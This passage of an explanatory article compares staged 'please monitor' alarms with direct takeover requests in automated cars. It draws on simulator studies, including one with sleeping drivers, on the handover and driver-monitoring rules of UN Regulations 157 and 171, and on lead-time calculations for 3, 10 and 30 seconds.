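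In the simulator, 41 drivers played games on a tablet while the car drove through a town at 50 km/h. With the staged alarm, the car sounded a gong and said "Please monitor" 12 seconds before each crossing, and the automation kept driving. If pedestrians stepped out, the car issued a takeover request 7 seconds later, which left 5 seconds before a collision. If nobody was crossing, the request to monitor ended after the crossing. On another drive, the car gave only the takeover request, also 5 seconds before a collision. Each drive had five crossings, two with pedestrians.

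The researchers analysed the driving of 38 people and the eye movements of 34:

| | Staged alarm | Takeover request only |
|---|---|---|
| Already looking at the road when the takeover request sounded | 61 of 68 takeovers | 15 of 67 takeovers |
| First hand on the wheel | 0.38 s before the request | 2.64 s after it |
| Started braking | 1.86 s after the request | 2.30 s after it |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
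| Workload (NASA-TLX, out of 100) | 20.6 | 26.5 |
| Satisfaction with the system (out of 100) | 88.5 | 80.6 |

The differences in times and ratings were statistically significant, and 31 of the 38 drivers preferred the staged alarm. Drivers had a hand on the wheel 3 seconds sooner but braked only 0.44 seconds sooner, probably because the situation called for braking rather than steering. Even so, Lu and colleagues calculate that braking for another 0.44 seconds at 8 m/s² slows the car by a further 13 km/h.

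The staged alarm works by spreading out the steps of a takeover. Drivers looked up an average of 1.85 seconds after the request to look, and the slowest took 3.84 seconds, so everyone had looked at the road well before the takeover request. After that request, they only had to recognise the danger and brake. Drivers who got the takeover request alone had to look up, recognise the danger and brake within 5 seconds. In effect, the staged alarm turns a Level 3 car into a Level 2 car for a few seconds, and the car returns to Level 3 if nothing happens.

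The request to look didn't make drivers take over needlessly. They braked in only one of 114 approaches to an empty crossing. They spent about as much time on their games between crossings as without the staged alarm.

In 7 of the 68 takeovers, drivers looked up from the game but had gone back to it by the time the takeover request sounded. A longer interval between the two stages would probably lead more drivers to do this, while a much shorter one would leave them little time to prepare.

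#### When the takeover request never came

On a final drive, the car prompted drivers to look but issued no takeover request when pedestrians stepped out. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians while watching the road with their hands on the wheel. All three said they had been relying on the takeover request. The other drivers took an average of 2.37 seconds to start braking, compared with 1.82 seconds at their second takeover with the staged alarm.

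The researchers had told drivers that the takeover request would come only if the car detected the danger. Some still waited for the car, as some did on the test track, where drivers had also been given an explanation beforehand but watched an obstacle and hit it. A more specific message, such as "Watch for pedestrians and brake if you need to", might work better than "Please monitor", because it makes clear that the driver has to judge the situation.

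Drivers may also stop responding to the first stage. In the experiment, a takeover request followed two of every five requests to look. Most real crossings are empty most of the time, so an owner would get far more requests to look that weren't followed by a takeover request. A car could make fewer of these by using traffic data or the time of day as well as the map.

A request to look at the road could also come before a request for approval, although Lu and colleagues tested it only with takeovers. The car would show its proposal after the driver had looked up from the tablet, so the driver would be less likely to approve it without checking the road.

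### Thirty seconds for a sleeping driver

A much longer lead time allows for a driver who is far less prepared. In a simulator study by Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, 24 people slept in a reclined seat for up to an hour while the car drove. The takeover request then gave them 30 seconds:

1. The seat moved upright, a red steering wheel appeared on the display, and a voice asked the driver to take over.
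2. A warning tone sounded every 5 seconds.
3. From the 25th second, the tone was continuous.
4. After 30 seconds, the car came to a stop.

Drivers took 16.4 seconds on average to switch off the automation, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds. The request to take over woke them on 47 drives, and they were already awake on 44, including 24 on which they had not been allowed to sleep. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would take 29.2 seconds, so even a 30-second limit leaves the slowest drivers little time to spare.

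Drivers who answer in time may still be unfit to drive. When the takeover request woke people from sleep deeper than the lightest stage, their heart rate in the first half-minute of manual driving was 9.5 beats per minute higher than if they had already been awake. Slow brain waves typical of sleep were also stronger. The drivers were therefore both stressed and half asleep, and an earlier analysis of the same experiment found that they made more driving errors after waking from these deeper stages.

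These drivers were unusually tired because the researchers had told them to sleep no more than four hours the night before. Still, Tomzig and colleagues sensibly recommend avoiding such awakenings or giving drivers time to recover before they drive. A request for approval would not solve the problem, because a driver who has just woken up can press a button long before they can judge a gap in traffic.

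### The rules for handing over control

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane without the driver watching. Its 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, allows speeds up to 130 km/h. The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand" and the automatic stop that follows an unanswered request a "minimum risk manoeuvre".

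The car must keep driving after it asks for a takeover, unlike the test cars that switched off lane keeping when they gave the warning. It may slow down, but it may stop only if the situation requires it. The alarm must combine a visual signal with sound or vibration, and within 4 seconds it must become more insistent and include vibration or a similar physical signal. Any film or game on the car's own screens must stop as soon as the alarm starts.

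If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts the minimum risk manoeuvre at least 10 seconds after the alarm began. If the car or its automation has a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start at once. The car switches on its hazard lights and normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² until it stops. It must choose the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder if it can change lanes. Cars that drive themselves above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes.

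For an event the car knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. Using the 10-second wait and braking at 4 m/s², the distance needed is easy to work out:

| Speed | Travelled in 10 s | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

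The car needs less distance if it slows down while it waits for the driver, and may need more if it has to reach the hard shoulder. When the problem is unexpected, such as missing lane markings or a load fallen from a truck, the car must ask the driver as soon as it detects it.

The rules are meant to prevent a crash when the driver responds slowly. The car must be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle or in a blocked lane, and if a collision is imminent, it must brake as hard as necessary without waiting for the driver. The car must therefore handle the stationary obstacle in the earlier stopping example, even if a takeover request has sounded.

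Regulation 157 also makes it hard to take over by accident. After a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel ends automated driving only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. Pressing the brake without holding the wheel slows the car but leaves the automated steering on, so the car keeps steering if a startled driver brakes during a swerve.

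The 10-second wait would be too short for most of the sleeping drivers in the simulator, but the rules don't allow drivers to sleep. The car must keep checking for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movements. If it hasn't confirmed at least two such signs in the last 30 seconds, it must give a warning, and if that warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must ask for a takeover. A driver who dozes off could sleep for about 45 seconds before the takeover request, and the car would begin its stop at least 10 seconds after that.

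### The rules for asking approval

Requests for approval come under a different regulation, the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers Level 2 cars. It distinguishes manoeuvres that the driver commands, those that the car proposes and the driver confirms, and those that the car starts by itself.

When a manoeuvre needs the driver's confirmation, the car must show its proposal and give the driver enough time to answer. It must not start the manoeuvre unless the driver confirms. Even then, the car must check that the path is clear and that the reason for the manoeuvre still exists.

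If the driver does not respond, a manoeuvre that the car starts by itself goes ahead, as under a veto rule. The car must give the driver enough notice to react and, where possible, should announce the manoeuvre at least 3 seconds in advance. Drivers in the traffic jam study complained that 6 seconds was too short, although a Level 2 driver should already know what is in the next lane. The original text leaves most of the detailed requirements for these manoeuvres open.

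Regulation 171 would not allow the manoeuvre in the delivery van example, because a car may not change into a lane meant for oncoming traffic, even with the driver's approval. The rural overtaking systems tested at Ulm would therefore need different rules, whereas a lane change on a motorway fits the existing ones.

The car may not start any manoeuvre if it has detected that the driver is disengaged. Above 10 km/h, a driver who looks away and doesn't respond gets a series of warnings, with these latest times:

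| Time since the driver looked away | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 s | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 s | Repeats the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
| 13 s | Tells the driver to take over at once |
| 18 s | Begins to bring itself to a safe stop |

So even a car that normally asks for approval falls back on a direct-response alarm, and then on stopping by itself.

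A driver may confirm a lane change and then look away. In May 2026, the UK proposed requiring manufacturers to describe what the car does if it detects that the driver is disengaged during a manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page that tracks changes to the regulation. If the car is already halfway into the next lane, finishing the lane change may be safer than cancelling it.

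### Choosing an alarm for 3, 10 and 30 seconds

The following comparison is inferred from the figures above and in earlier sections, not measured in an experiment. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a blocked lane and could either stop or change lanes. A lane change takes 1.9 seconds, gentle braking is 4 m/s² and firm braking is 6 m/s².

| Lead time | Distance | Latest start for gentle braking | Latest start for firm braking | Latest start for a lane change |
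|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 83 m | Already too late | 0.7 s | 1.1 s |
| 10 s | 278 m | 6.5 s | 7.7 s | 8.1 s |
| 30 s | 833 m | 26.5 s | 27.7 s | 28.1 s |

#### 3 seconds

Neither alarm gives the driver enough time. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost all drivers crashed with a lead time of 2 seconds, and the 3 seconds available here is little better. A driver with the average reaction time of 2.72 seconds would start braking 8 metres from the obstacle and hit it at over 90 km/h. The car should brake immediately, since a deceleration of 4.6 m/s² would stop it in time, and use the alarm to tell the driver what it is doing.

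If a failure prevents the car from braking, the car has to issue a takeover request, because only the driver can still act. A request for approval would waste the little time left.

#### 10 seconds

A takeover request could work, because an average driver would still have about 200 metres left after reacting. A request for approval is riskier if the car keeps its speed. Drivers in the study with the sideways view took an average of 6.9 seconds to approve, and the car should already have begun to brake gently by then.

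The car can gain time by slowing down as soon as the alarm sounds. If it brakes at 2 m/s² to 50 km/h, it reaches the obstacle after 16.5 seconds instead of 10, and it can wait until 14.8 seconds to start braking gently to a stop. This gives most drivers enough time to look and approve a lane change, as long as the car asks one simple question and stops if it gets no answer.

The car should ask for approval if it only needs to know whether the next lane is free, and ask the driver to take over if it can't steer safely past the obstacle. The slower speed also helps with a takeover, because after the 10-second wait in Regulation 157, the car would be 91 metres from the obstacle and would need only 24 metres to stop.

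#### 30 seconds

The car has time to ask for approval and, if that fails, to ask for a takeover. At 100 km/h, the car travels 374 metres during a 10-second wait after the takeover request and a gentle stop, so it can hold its speed for 16.5 seconds before it must request the takeover.

The car could ask the driver to look at the road immediately and show its proposal 4 seconds later. The driver would then have about 12 seconds to answer. If the driver refused or stayed silent, the car could still ask the driver to take over, and stop by itself if the driver did not respond. It should not repeat the proposal, because a driver who has ignored it for 12 seconds may not be able to judge the road at all.

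If the automation can't continue beyond the limit in any lane, for example because the motorway ends, the car has nothing useful to propose. It should use the whole 30 seconds for the takeover, starting with a request to look, so the driver has time to settle before taking the wheel.
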